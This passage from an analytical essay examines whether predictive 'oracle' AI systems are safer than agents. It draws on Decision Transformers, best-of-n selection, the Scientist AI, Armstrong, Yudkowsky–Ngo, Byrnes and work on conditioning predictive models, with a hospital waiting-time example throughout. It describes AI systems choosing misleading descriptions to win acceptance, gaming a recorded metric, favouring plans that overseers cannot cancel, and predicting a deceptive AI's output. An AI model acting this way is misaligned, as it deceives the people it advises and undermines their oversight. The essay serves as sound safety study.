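The Decision Transformer turned this idea into a working system. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as an alternative to the usual ways of training by reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). It uses the same kind of neural network as a language model and is trained on records of past behaviour. Each step in a record lists the situation, the action, and the total reward that followed from that point on. The network learns to predict the next action from the rest. To get good behaviour,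 the user replaces the recorded total with a high target and lets the network predict the next action.

For the hospital, this would mean training a network on the records of many managers, each labelled with the wait that manager ended up with. The manager would then type in 45 minutes and ask for the next action. Training would reward the network only for predicting what managers did, so typing in 120 minutes would produce the behaviour of managers whose waits were long.

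Asking for a high return can also fail when returns depend on luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling environment with three actions. One always gives a reward of 1 and is the best choice, while the other two give random rewards. A model asked for a high return picks the gambles, because the highest returns in its data came from lucky gambles. The paper shows that this failure persists even with infinite data, and that such models can reliably reach only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment. The *Survey* cites a 2022 proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the method finds the best policy only if the environment is almost free of chance, the data cover expert behaviour, and each level of return points to a single best action.

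Recent work keeps the basic idea and tries to repair it. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models conditioned on a desired return, a goal or a future state, and variants that replace the raw return with an estimate of how good a position is. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels the recorded games so that random events distort the estimates less. These repairs bring back some of the value calculations that the Decision Transformer was meant to avoid, as one would expect if Levine and Lázaro-Gredilla are right about chance.

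*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) examines tasks in which the goal changes partway through. If whatever sets the goals uses only information the model can also observe, the latest goal is the only one the model needs to choose its next action. This is good evidence that a goal can come entirely from the query, but weaker evidence about a general question-answering system, because the builders of these models labelled every record with its result and designed the input to take a target. *DT-JEPA* (2026), which reviews the successors of the Decision Transformer, concludes that the information they are conditioned on is central to how well they generalise.

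### Picking the best of many answers

The manager could ask the predictor for a hundred proposals of the kind hospitals ordinarily make, without mentioning success, then keep the one with the lowest expected recorded wait. Her goal doesn't influence any individual proposal, and on average only one in a hundred uses the clock trick. But she will keep the clock trick if it appears even once, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The chance is just under 10 per cent with ten proposals and over 99 per cent with five hundred.

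(If each proposal came with one randomly drawn wait in place of an accurate average, the trick would win about 45 per cent of the time, mostly because some nurses would look better than they are.)

Developers use this method on language models under the name "best-of-n". They draw n answers, score them and keep the best. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that a particular answer is kept. It is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than this one, raised to the power n, minus the chance that a random answer scores strictly lower, also raised to the power n. For the later clock this gives 1 − 0.99^n, as above. The formula also implies that no answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so n limits the increase here as 1/p(G) does in conditioning.

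Researchers often measure the overall shift by the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, weighted by the new probabilities. Many papers had stated that for best-of-n it equals

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula gives only an upper bound. For a hundred hospital proposals, it gives 3.62, while the true figure is 2.61. The formula also grows without limit as n increases, but the true figure here cannot exceed 4.61, the value at which the manager always gets the trick. The bound is close when each individual answer is improbable, as with long texts, and loose when a few answers are common. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to several other measures of divergence.

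Beirami and colleagues cite studies in which best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of several samples, matched or beat reinforcement learning at raising a score for a given amount of drift from the original model. A manager who presses "try again" until she likes the answer is also optimising, with her own approval as the score. She may not notice that she is supplying a goal, which the predictor itself may lack.

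### What Bengio and colleagues concede

In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues list several ways in which their system differs from an agent trained by reward. One is that it answers questions of every type, not just those about how to reach a goal. But they acknowledge that asking it for action plans could introduce a degree of agency and bring back the risks of instrumental goals, the subgoals that help with almost any aim. Their reasons are that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation, and that a goal hard to reach within the safety rules might lead the system to loopholes.

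The first reason can be made exact. Beirami and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result of a common way of training language models, which rewards good answers and penalizes drift from the model's original behaviour. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by e to the power of its reward divided by the size of the penalty. If the penalty has size 1 and the reward is the logarithm of p(G given a), the result is p(a) × p(G given a), divided by the total. This is the same as the predictor's answer about successful hospitals. An agent trained to pursue success, but held close to ordinary behaviour, would therefore choose actions with the same probabilities as a predictor that has no goal.

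If the manager takes the most probable plan instead of sampling one, she gets the nurse plan for targets above about 48 minutes and the clock trick for shorter ones. The "mimicking" therefore goes from mild to nearly complete as the goal gets harder.

A sensible-looking restriction can make things worse, which supports the second reason. Suppose the manager asks which change got the recorded wait below 50 minutes for less than a million. That budget rules out the nurses, and the later clock's share of the successes rises from 42 per cent to 90 per cent. Each extra requirement shrinks the set of successes, and the trick may be one of the few left.

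Bengio and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to ask the question about an imagined world where the system's answer has no influence. That may help with other problems, but it would not change any number in the hospital table, because the tilt comes from assuming success, not from anyone reading the answer. The second is a guardrail, an additional check that estimates whether a proposed action would cause harm. It could catch the clock trick if its rules counted misleading records as harmful, but would probably miss it if they covered only injuries to patients.

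The guardrail can also reject questions whose premise is too improbable. Bengio and colleagues propose this because probabilities become unreliable when the premise is nearly impossible, but it also limits 1/p(G). With a threshold of 5 per cent, the premise could make no action more than 20 times as likely. The guardrail would allow the question about 60 minutes but reject those about 50 and 40. It would also reject the question from a manager who honestly hoped to reach 50 minutes by treating patients faster.

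## Advice that depends on the reader following it

The chances of success above are for hospitals that have already made a change. The manager has not yet done so, and no plan will shorten her waits unless she accepts it and her staff carry it out. Stuart Armstrong used this point in *Tools versus agents* (2012) to argue against Karnofsky's idea of a tool AI. He concluded that such a tool would be only slightly safer than an agent.

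### Plans that people will follow to the end

Armstrong assumes that the AI is superintelligent, has only the objectives its users give it, and ranks plans by their results. If the users ask it to prevent human suffering, killing everybody may rank above curing all diseases. An agent would carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would print both, and the users could pick the second. Armstrong expects a real list to be much longer, with many variations on killing everyone and possibly no acceptable plan. He grants that even this list would be valuable, because it would show the builders that they had specified the goal badly and let them try again. The list helps only if the builders can understand the plans and read them safely.

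His next premise is that a plan's results depend on what people do with it. He imagines a plan that consists of killing named people one after another. An agent could carry out the plan itself. People acting on a tool's advice would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop, so the plan would achieve little, and the tool would not propose it. Ranking plans by their expected results would exclude this plan, but it would also favor any plan that people cannot stop once it is under way, or will not want to stop until it is too late.

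The effect also appears in ordinary cases. Suppose the manager can hire her nurses in two rounds, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the hospital's board will cancel the second. With half the nurses, the average recorded wait would be about 82 minutes, and she would almost never get it below an hour. The risk of cancellation therefore lowers her overall chance of getting below an hour from 16 per cent to about 12. If she instead hires all the nurses under a contract the board cannot cancel, her chance stays at 16 per cent. An oracle that ranks plans by their chance of success will put the contract first, though its ranking takes no account of whether boards should be able to change their minds.

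Armstrong adds that anyone following the plan can also use the AI. The best plans may therefore involve building another AI with suitable motives, removing the tool's restrictions, or constantly asking it for more advice. Suppose the oracle could cut the average wait by another five minutes by redrawing the nurses' rota every week. The chance of getting the average wait below an hour would rise from 16 to 31 per cent, and "hire nurses and consult the oracle weekly" would rank above "hire nurses".

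This is what Armstrong means when he says that the AI may have no preferences while its plans do. For a wide range of goals, ranking plans by their results favours certain features, such as being hard to cancel and making more use of the AI. Google Maps tends to choose motorways in much the same way, although neither the program nor the driver needs to care about motorways. The word "preferences" is a little misleading, since the weekly consultation ranks higher only because it works, and a good human consultant who could improve the rota would rank higher too. But the manager would still rely on the oracle more, without anyone having decided that she should.

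### The standard for a good summary

Armstrong thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in Karnofsky's requirement that the tool summarise its calculation for the user. The best plan for a hard problem will probably look like a list of instructions to fund one laboratory, email a certain politician and type a long series of commands. Nobody could tell the plan's purpose from the instructions, so people would have to judge it by the summary. The AI would therefore need a standard for what makes a summary good.

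One possible standard for a good summary is that people in the future would agree it was good. A plan to lobotomise everyone, summarised as a cure, might then score very well, because the lobotomised would agree. A standard that ignores people's reactions avoids this, but it might leave something out, such as human autonomy, and the AI would sacrifice whatever was omitted. Armstrong concludes that the summary standard plays the role that a utility function plays in an agent. The builders have to get it right in advance, and mistakes in it are just as dangerous. They can't have people compare sample summaries and choose the best, because those people wouldn't know what was being summarised. They could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong considers better than nothing.

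Some summaries do have a good standard. If the manager asks for the probability that the actual wait will fall below 75 minutes, the logarithmic score described earlier rewards the oracle for reporting the probability it believes, and she can compare its past forecasts with what happened. Armstrong's problem remains for everything she didn't ask about.

### By its result if carried out, or by the result of displaying it

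In the discussion under Armstrong's post, commenters noticed that "the best plan according to P" can mean two things. A tool might look for the plan that would do best on P if somebody carried it out, and report it correctly. Or it might look for the output that will do best on P once people have read it. If P is the chance of a recorded wait below 60 minutes, the two scores for an action a are

score if carried out = p(G given do(a))

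score if displayed = p(she accepts a, as described) × p(G given do(a)).

The second formula leaves out the case where she rejects the plan, because her wait then stays near 95 minutes and she has almost no chance of reaching the target. Suppose she would accept the nurses with probability 0.7, and the later clock with probability 0.05 if the oracle described it honestly but 0.8 if it wrote something like "measure waits from first clinical contact, as modern hospitals do".

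| Plan and description | Score if carried out | Chance she accepts | Score if displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire nurses | 0.159 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Later clock, honest description | 0.933 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Later clock, misleading description | 0.933 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

The clock wins on the first score, however it is described. The manager will probably see the trick and refuse it. The misleading description wins on the second score by a factor of nearly seven. It would still win if it persuaded her much less often, because the clock scores higher than the nurses whenever she accepts it more than 12 per cent of the time. If she employed someone to check the descriptions, that person would have to catch at least 85 per cent of the misleading ones for the nurses to score higher.

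As long as every description is honest, the second score gives better advice than the first. It ranks the nurses above the clock because this manager would refuse the clock. One commenter made the same point about Armstrong's example, arguing that operators would never accept a plan to kill everybody, so a tool that took their reaction into account would not offer it. The danger arises when the system is scored by acceptance and also chooses the description.

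The first score neither rewards nor penalizes a misleading description, so the description still needs its own standard. "If carried out" also has to mean "if people complete every step". If it means only "if people start", the contract that the board cannot cancel will still score higher than hiring in two rounds.

An oracle could adopt the second score because its builders trained it on the results of its advice. If they trained it only on whether users approved, the misleading clock would still beat the nurses, but only by 0.8 to 0.7. The user's question can also introduce the second score. The manager might ask, "What could you tell me that would get the recorded wait below an hour?" The correct answer is the misleading description. She might instead ask the oracle to suppose that the wait fell below an hour after it advised her, and to say what it had advised. If the three outputs in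 the table were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the misleading one 83 per cent likely. A predictor that wasn't trying to persuade her would be right to report this, and she would then have read the misleading description.

### Is the danger in the plan or in the planner?

Yudkowsky also replied to Karnofsky in 2012, objecting that "describe the consequences to the user" sounds harmless only because it is in English. A program would have to do something like model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and choose the explanation on that basis. It would then be searching over outputs by their effect on a reader, even though the intended effect is a true belief.

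Simple requirements on the explanation don't remove the problem. Yudkowsky relayed a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The AI tells him that he will certainly die soon, he takes his own life in despair, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate, so requiring accuracy would not have prevented this. If the AI is scored only on the outcome, it can also use falsehoods.

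People also can't always check the reasons for a plan. When the chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, biologists may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and he admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestion. Comparing the two scores gives part of an answer. The manager's approval is an independent check on the clock trick if the oracle selects plans without regard to whether she will approve them. It stops being independent once her approval counts towards the score, because the oracle is then selecting for plans she will approve, including any whose flaws she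 misses.

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated whether a system that writes down plans for humans to read is any safer than one that acts. Ngo pointed to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, which recognises objects without selecting them for their consequences. He asked why a planning system couldn't select its plans in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied that a plan is a path to an outcome. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine with no mind, which emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. Some of those outputs would kill the people operating it, because killing them would lead to more paperclips. On this view the danger comes from a strong search for outputs that achieve a difficult result, whether or not anything inside the searcher resembles a wish. He thought that sending a DNA sequence straight to a laboratory is no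 more dangerous than having humans read it and retype it into an email. A character called John takes the same position in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022). He says the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people wrongly place it in the AI that makes the decisions.

Ngo then described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for that situation, even if nobody is in it. Such a system produces plans that would achieve goals, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in the situation it is actually in. Yudkowsky accepted that this was coherent and that the system might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He doubted that ordinary training would produce it, since a system trained on hypothetical problems might not end up with goals limited to them. He added that anyone could give it the real world as its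 "hypothetical" situation. Nate Soares, the moderator, suggested that many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed there was a difference but said a single line of code would be enough to remove it.

The hospital table supports Yudkowsky and Ngo on different points. The clock trick ranks first on the "if carried out" score, although the calculation includes no model of the manager, as Yudkowsky would expect. A better-behaved planner would not help as long as the target was the recorded wait. But the misleading description ranks first only on the second score, so it does matter what the planner is selecting for. A planner of Ngo's kind would show the manager a bad plan that she could recognise and refuse. This advantage mostly disappears if the plan is too complicated for her to recognise as bad, and Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with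 such plans.

Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if a system designing molecular machines spent 1 per cent of its thinking on how to kill its operators, the operators would die. The share of effort spent on manipulation matters less than whether the system works out how to do it. An oracle that scores descriptions by the result of displaying them will select a misleading one if it scores highest, even if it is the only misleading one among a hundred.

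Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed most about what training would produce. Yudkowsky said a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones is possible in principle, but the first system trained to drive red cars would probably drive blue ones too. By the same reasoning, a system good enough to invent powerful plans would probably be good at modelling people. Ngo observed that AI systems already beat humans at many tasks without searching generally enough to try taking over the world, and Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward a system would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at its engineering task. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test, because evolution rewarded humans for toolmaking and scheming against rivals, and those abilities later turned out to be enough to build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never rewarded.

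### Looking inside, and comparing plans

Several of Armstrong's commenters thought he had assumed an opaque AI. Karnofsky's tools were supposed to be programs whose workings people understand. If engineers can read a planner's reasoning, they can see whether it includes a forecast of the reader's reaction. One commenter suggested that weaker AIs could monitor a reasoner too fast for humans to follow. Another gave the example of a spam filter: nobody can interpret every number in it, but engineers know how the method works and what to adjust. A third replied that, apart from a few simple methods, most machine learning was already much harder to interpret than that.

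To rule out the second score, engineers only need to know whether the probability of acceptance affects which plan the oracle selects. In a program like Karnofsky's, with separate steps for predicting and reporting, they could find this out by reading the code. That wouldn't work for a large neural network, because no line of its code shows how it selects a plan.

The manager can also ask for several plans and compare them. If the oracle scores each plan by what would happen if the manager followed it, this works as well as the earlier table of forecasts did, at least for short lists of simple plans.

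If the oracle scores its output by the result of displaying it, however, it will choose a list the way it would choose a single plan. Suppose the manager sees both the nurses and the misleadingly described clock, and picks the clock half the time and the nurses 40 per cent of the time. Her chance of getting below an hour is then 0.5 × 0.933 + 0.4 × 0.159, or about 0.53. Showing her the clock alone gives 0.75, so the oracle would leave the nurses off the list. Armstrong similarly suggests that an AI which keeps adjusting its list to readers' reactions might settle on one irresistible plan. He also notes that if an AI knows people will never carry out certain plans, it can describe those plans however it likes, since nobody will find out whether the descriptions were true.

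### An oracle that does not model its own effects

In 2019, Steven Byrnes proposed keeping the reader's reaction out of the calculation. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a predictor whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It learns by predicting hidden pieces of data, as language models do. It may learn from news reports that a certain supercomputer is running an AI project, but it doesn't conclude that it is that project or connect its outputs with anything that happens later.

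Someone who wants a cure for cancer would ask Byrnes's oracle for the least improbable scenario in which anybody discovers one in the next ten years. It might describe scientists who combine two therapies, and the user could then try the combination. This method plans by assuming success, so in the hospital example it would still favour the clock trick when the target was very low. Byrnes recognised a version of this problem. The scenario might involve a plague that wipes out humanity, and the answer might leave the plague out because the model treated it as an irrelevant detail. He proposed checking how improbable the scenario was and asking follow-up questions about side effects, and he expected the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative. His oracle could make the clock trick look good by leaving things out, but it would have no reason to choose its wording based on whether this manager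 would accept the trick.

The oracle might still learn about itself from outside. Once newspapers reported that an AI had cured cancer, the oracle would include that AI in its model of the world, as it would anything else in the news, and its next scenario might have scientists consulting that AI. Byrnes therefore suggested asking about discoveries by people with no access to any AI oracle.

The main objection in the comments was that nobody knows how to build such a system. A predictor often does better if it knows that it affects the world, so good training might produce a self-model whether or not the designers want one. Byrnes conceded that one of his three examples, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, was less obviously free of a self-model than he had thought. Another commenter doubted that anyone could remove all traces of the system's influence from the data. At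 a company where he had worked, engineers had anonymised customer records to the legal standard and later found that they could still narrow each one down to about three people. Byrnes replied that he wanted to leave the data alone and remove the system's knowledge of its own workings, which he saw as a software design problem.

Byrnes's later posts were more cautious. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) replaced the original proposal, and *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) describes how it could fail. If people interact with such a predictor and it builds those interactions into its world model, it can begin to give manipulative answers instead of pure predictions. He then described a "non-consequentialist oracle", which searches its world model for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess without modelling the guess's effects. He said how to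 build one was an open question. He had also defended oracle research more generally in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, but in 2022 he added a note saying that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) calls an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores the effects of its predictions and "consequence-aware" if it takes them into account. It also explains why training may not determine which kind engineers get. Suppose they train the manager's oracle to predict hospital waits, using records from before it was installed. Nobody had read any predictions then, so both kinds of oracle would make the same forecasts and get the same score. Their forecasts would differ only once the manager started reading them. A consequence-blind oracle seems more likely, because modelling a reader who isn't there takes extra work and doesn't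 improve the training score. But a good score on the old records can't confirm that the oracle is consequence-blind.

### Evidence on persuasion

The "displayed" score matters only if an AI can change what people accept. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

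The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than that. In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters got extra coaching, including practice against the AI, and still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to writing messages as long and as fast as a human's. It made 12 checkable claims per conversation under those limits, compared with about 37 without them.

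In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and talking to the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and after about four and a half months neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

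Among people who at first opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, against 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. That is well above the 12 per cent acceptance at which the misleading clock beats the nurses, although agreeing with a policy in a paid survey is much easier than changing how a hospital keeps its records. Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how far participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. If the manager is no better at noticing inaccuracy, she can't rely on her own sense of being misled. A strict limit on the length of the oracle's advice might help, but even the restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

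The experiments measure what these systems can do when researchers tell them to persuade, so the results don't show that a system asked for plain advice would try to win the reader over. Biased advice wouldn't show this on its own either. If an oracle recommended AI software to hospitals more often than human consultants did, it might have learned the habit from enthusiastic marketing, or the software might really be the best option.

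A better test would keep the hospital's figures fixed and vary only what the oracle knows about the manager. In one run it might learn that she questions everything, and in another that she accepts whatever she is told. Her staff's willingness to cooperate should stay the same, since that affects whether a plan works after she has chosen it. An oracle that scores plans by what would happen if they were carried out might explain more to the sceptical manager, but it should recommend the same change to both. If it recommends the nurses to the sceptical manager and the clock to the trusting one, then how likely she is to accept a plan is affecting which plan it chooses. The test would not show whether that came from the oracle's training or from the way she worded the question.

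## Questions about what an agent would do

The manager might prefer to ask "What would an expert manager do?", which is about other people and doesn't ask for advice. It has a true answer whether or not anyone at her hospital wants shorter waits. An expert manager has already settled the four things that "What should I do?" leaves open, so the oracle only needs to forecast what the expert would choose.

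But the expert's goal may differ from the manager's. Suppose that 95 of every 100 managers reputed to be experts care about the actual wait, and would start the clock later only 1 per cent of the time. The other five care about the recorded wait and would do it 80 per cent of the time. An accurate oracle will report about a 5 per cent chance that an expert would start the clock later, and it can do so without distinguishing good experts from bad ones. But if the manager copies an expert picked at random, she adopts that expert's goal along with the choice.

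### Describing an expert and writing as one

An AI can describe what experts would choose without taking their point of view or promoting any of their choices. The statement "About 5 per cent of expert managers would start the clock later" may help the manager choose, but an auditor could also use it to decide how many hospitals to inspect.

Suppose she asks for the memo that an expert manager would send to the board. The oracle has to produce one memo, and real managers write memos to get their proposals approved. An accurate imitation will therefore open with the shorter waits, put the cost on page four and perhaps leave out the cheaper alternative. The earlier misleading description of the clock came from an oracle that scored its words by their effect on the reader. This oracle doesn't do that, and its wording is persuasive only because managers choose persuasive wording. The memo begins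 to serve the imitated manager's goal when a reader treats it as advice. It would not serve that goal if a historian of hospital administration read it only as an example of how managers write.

Over many turns, the imitation can also respond to events. If the board rejects the memo, the manager can type in the board's reasons and ask what the expert would write next, and the oracle produces a proposal that meets the objections. If the board accepts any one proposal with probability 0.3, at least one of five successive proposals succeeds 83 per cent of the time. Each output is still only a forecast of the next memo, but each refusal changes that memo in a way that brings the imitated manager's goal closer. The exchange as a whole therefore selects actions by their outcomes, as an agent does.

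Over a long exchange, the oracle also settles into imitating one kind of expert, and one unlikely draw on the first turn can fix the goal for everything that follows. At the start, there is a 5 per cent chance that the character cares about the recorded wait. If the first memo recommends starting the clock later, that memo becomes part of the evidence, and the chance rises to 81 per cent. If such managers treat other figures the way they treat waiting times, there is then about a 65 per cent chance that the next decision is a similar trick. An oracle that only described experts would have kept reporting a 5 per cent chance that an expert cares about the recorded wait.

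### Characters and the networks that produce them

A language model isn't told during training what the author of a text believed or wanted. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can still infer properties of the agent who probably wrote the text so far, and that these properties shape the continuation much as an author's intentions would. He meant this in a narrow sense, based it on a survey of other people's findings, and described the models as error-prone.

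*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, separates the network (the "simulator") from the characters in the text it produces (the "simulacra"). The laws of physics govern both a person with plans and a falling rock, and do not favor the plans. The essay argues that a predictor can likewise simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own. Stories give some support to this. Ambitious villains often fail through overconfidence, so a good predictor of stories will write the villain's blunder as well as the scheme, whereas a network that shared the villain's goals would leave the blunder out.

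The essay is about models trained only to predict. According to the essay, reinforcement learning usually leaves no such gap between the network and the agent. Developers now train most chatbots with both prediction and reinforcement learning, so the essay's account fits them less well than it fitted GPT-3, the 2020 model that prompted much of the essay.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbot behaviour as role play. It adds that once a chatbot can affect the world, through its user or through tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look moot. That is surely right for whoever receives the email. An engineer still needs the distinction, because a new prompt can remove a character but not a preference that training has put into the network.

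### Whose text the predictor predicts

Someone who asks for an expert's memo can't be sure that the oracle will predict what an expert would write. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. A user can tell the model that a certain text has appeared in front of the camera, but not that the text is genuine. The heading "Memo from an expert hospital manager" could appear on a real memo, a student's exercise, a consultancy's advertisement or a joke, and a good prediction has to allow for all of them.

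In informal trials, Hubinger and colleagues found that labeling a prompt as a research group's report strongly affected what GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, naming a research group, it wrote an introduction to a supposed solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just what such a report would sound like.

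They also asked the model to judge whether newspaper extracts were authentic. It often rejected an extract dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, though it might accept the same extract again when the date was 2100. They tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. A manager who asks for a hospital memo from 2040 may therefore get what a present-day author imagines such a memo would say.

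In another trial, the model wrote a short article about the future of AI and ended it by crediting "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model further on instructions, which may have taught it to call itself an AI, and the same prompt later gave different text. The reasoning behind the worry is stronger. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a machine by 2022. As AI systems improve, asking a model for excellent work increasingly means asking it to predict what an AI would produce.

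Suppose AI systems write 1 per cent of all hospital improvement plans, and one in 1,000 human plans and one in ten AI plans is outstanding. A predictor that has to continue an outstanding plan should then put the chance of an AI author at 50 per cent. If AI systems wrote a fifth of all plans, the chance would be 96 per cent. The predictor would then mostly be predicting what an AI would write, even though the manager never mentioned one in her question.

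Predicting what an AI would say could be harmless if that AI were harmless, but Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with the case where it isn't. If a user asks a predictor for a full solution to alignment published a year from now, every explanation for such a text is improbable, and one of them is that a deceptive AI published it to manipulate its readers. The predictor need not be very capable for this to be dangerous. They compare it to a human researcher doing his best to say what a malign superintelligence would say, whose advice nobody should take. The malign AI doesn't have to exist yet, as long as it is probable enough to compete with the other explanations.

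Their main remedy is to ask for predictions of humans who work without AI, and to train on texts labelled with their dates and web addresses so that users can specify both. This rules out asking how an AI would answer, even when that might produce a better answer. *Janus' Simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells the story of a user who got a poor answer from GPT, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer the same question. The rephrasing worked because it made GPT predict a super-smart AI's answer, and it is risky for the same reason.

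Predicting a human is safer but still has problems, especially over many turns. Hubinger and colleagues consider a company that runs itself by simulating a long interview with a successful chief executive. The simulated executive might infer from the questions that he is in a simulation and that his answers are running a company. The researchers don't know how he would react. An accurate predictor would reproduce his reaction, even if he began choosing his answers to influence people outside the simulation. And if the predictor treats itself as the author of the answer it is predicting, the question no longer constrains the answer, because any answer it gives would be a correct prediction.

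### Training on who said what

LawZero's Scientist AI differs from this kind of predictor in its training data. An ordinary language model trains on the sentence "A second desk shortens waits". The Scientist AI would train on something like "St Anne's Hospital stated in its 2025 annual report that a second desk shortens waits", which is true even if the desk didn't shorten waits. LawZero calls this transformation contextualization. Under the rules in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements go in as plain facts. Everything else goes in, by default, as a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

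The system must then infer whether the claim is true. Whenever a source asserts a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion, alongside others such as the hospital's wish to look good. Suppose the oracle begins at 50 per cent, and hospitals announce success 90 per cent of the time when a desk has worked and 60 per cent of the time when it hasn't. The announcement raises the probability only to 60 per cent. An audit that reports success 90 per cent of the time when the desk has worked and 10 per cent when it hasn't would raise it from 50 to 90 per cent. If fifty websites copy the hospital's announcement, and the oracle knows they copied it, the probability barely moves. Each copy would, however, make a model trained on the bare sentence more likely to repeat it.

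The system treats goals the same way. It uses a memo that argues for more nurses as evidence about the memo's author, who may have seen a shortage or may want a larger department. Training rewards the system for explaining the memo rather than continuing it in the author's voice.

Contextualization stops the AI from imitating by default, but it doesn't remove the ability. *Safety from Honesty* claims, as an advantage of the design, that the contextualized data keep everything an ordinary language model would need. In principle, someone could ask for the probability that the memo's next word is "nurses", do the same for every other word, pick one, and repeat. That would recreate the imitated manager one word at a time, using only honest probabilities. Contextualization therefore can't prevent imitation without some control over the questions.

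### Fact mode

Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public query the system only in "fact mode", the form of language that contextualization reserves for known information. The manager could ask whether a second desk shortens waits, which is a different question from whether experts recommend one. Experts might recommend a second desk 80 per cent of the time when it works 55 per cent of the time.

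In fact mode, "What should I do?" barely counts as a question, because the answer may not be a factual claim. *Safety from Honesty* gives the example "Red is the best color," which looks like a claim about the world but expresses a preference, so the system would store it as something a person said. "You should hire nurses" may be another such sentence, at least until the manager names a goal. The paper takes no position on whether moral claims have truth values, and limits its accuracy guarantees to claims that do.

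The paper itself raises the objection that most human writing outside mathematics and formal science consists of claims. A system trained mainly on records of who said what may not learn to use the factual form properly in other fields. It might answer "Does a second desk shorten waits?" with the probability that a respected source would say it does, rather than the probability that it does. This error would be hard to notice because the two answers agree wherever the respected sources are right.

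The reply is that one fact explains many statements. If second desks do shorten waits, that explains audits, complaints, budgets and newspaper stories in several languages, whereas a theory built only from people's opinions has to explain each separately. A system that seeks compact explanations should therefore learn the factual meaning. This is plausible for waiting times, which hospitals measure, but less convincing for a question like "Is this department well run?", where most of the evidence is opinion. The paper treats this as an assumption to test, for example by asking about the same claim in both forms and comparing the answers. It also concedes that the system might hold beliefs that never appear in its stated explanations.

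Another worry is that the system could explain its data with a theory that has an agent hidden in it, one with its own plans for the answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a theory needs a longer description, and the system halves a theory's starting probability for every extra bit. Ten bits of "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate plan would need many more. This penalty protects against agents that the data give no reason to believe in, but not against real AI writers whose texts are in the training data. The labels for source and date have to provide that protection. Fact mode also helps, because it gives the user a probability for a stated claim instead of a page of the other AI's prose.

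### Prices, patients and the law

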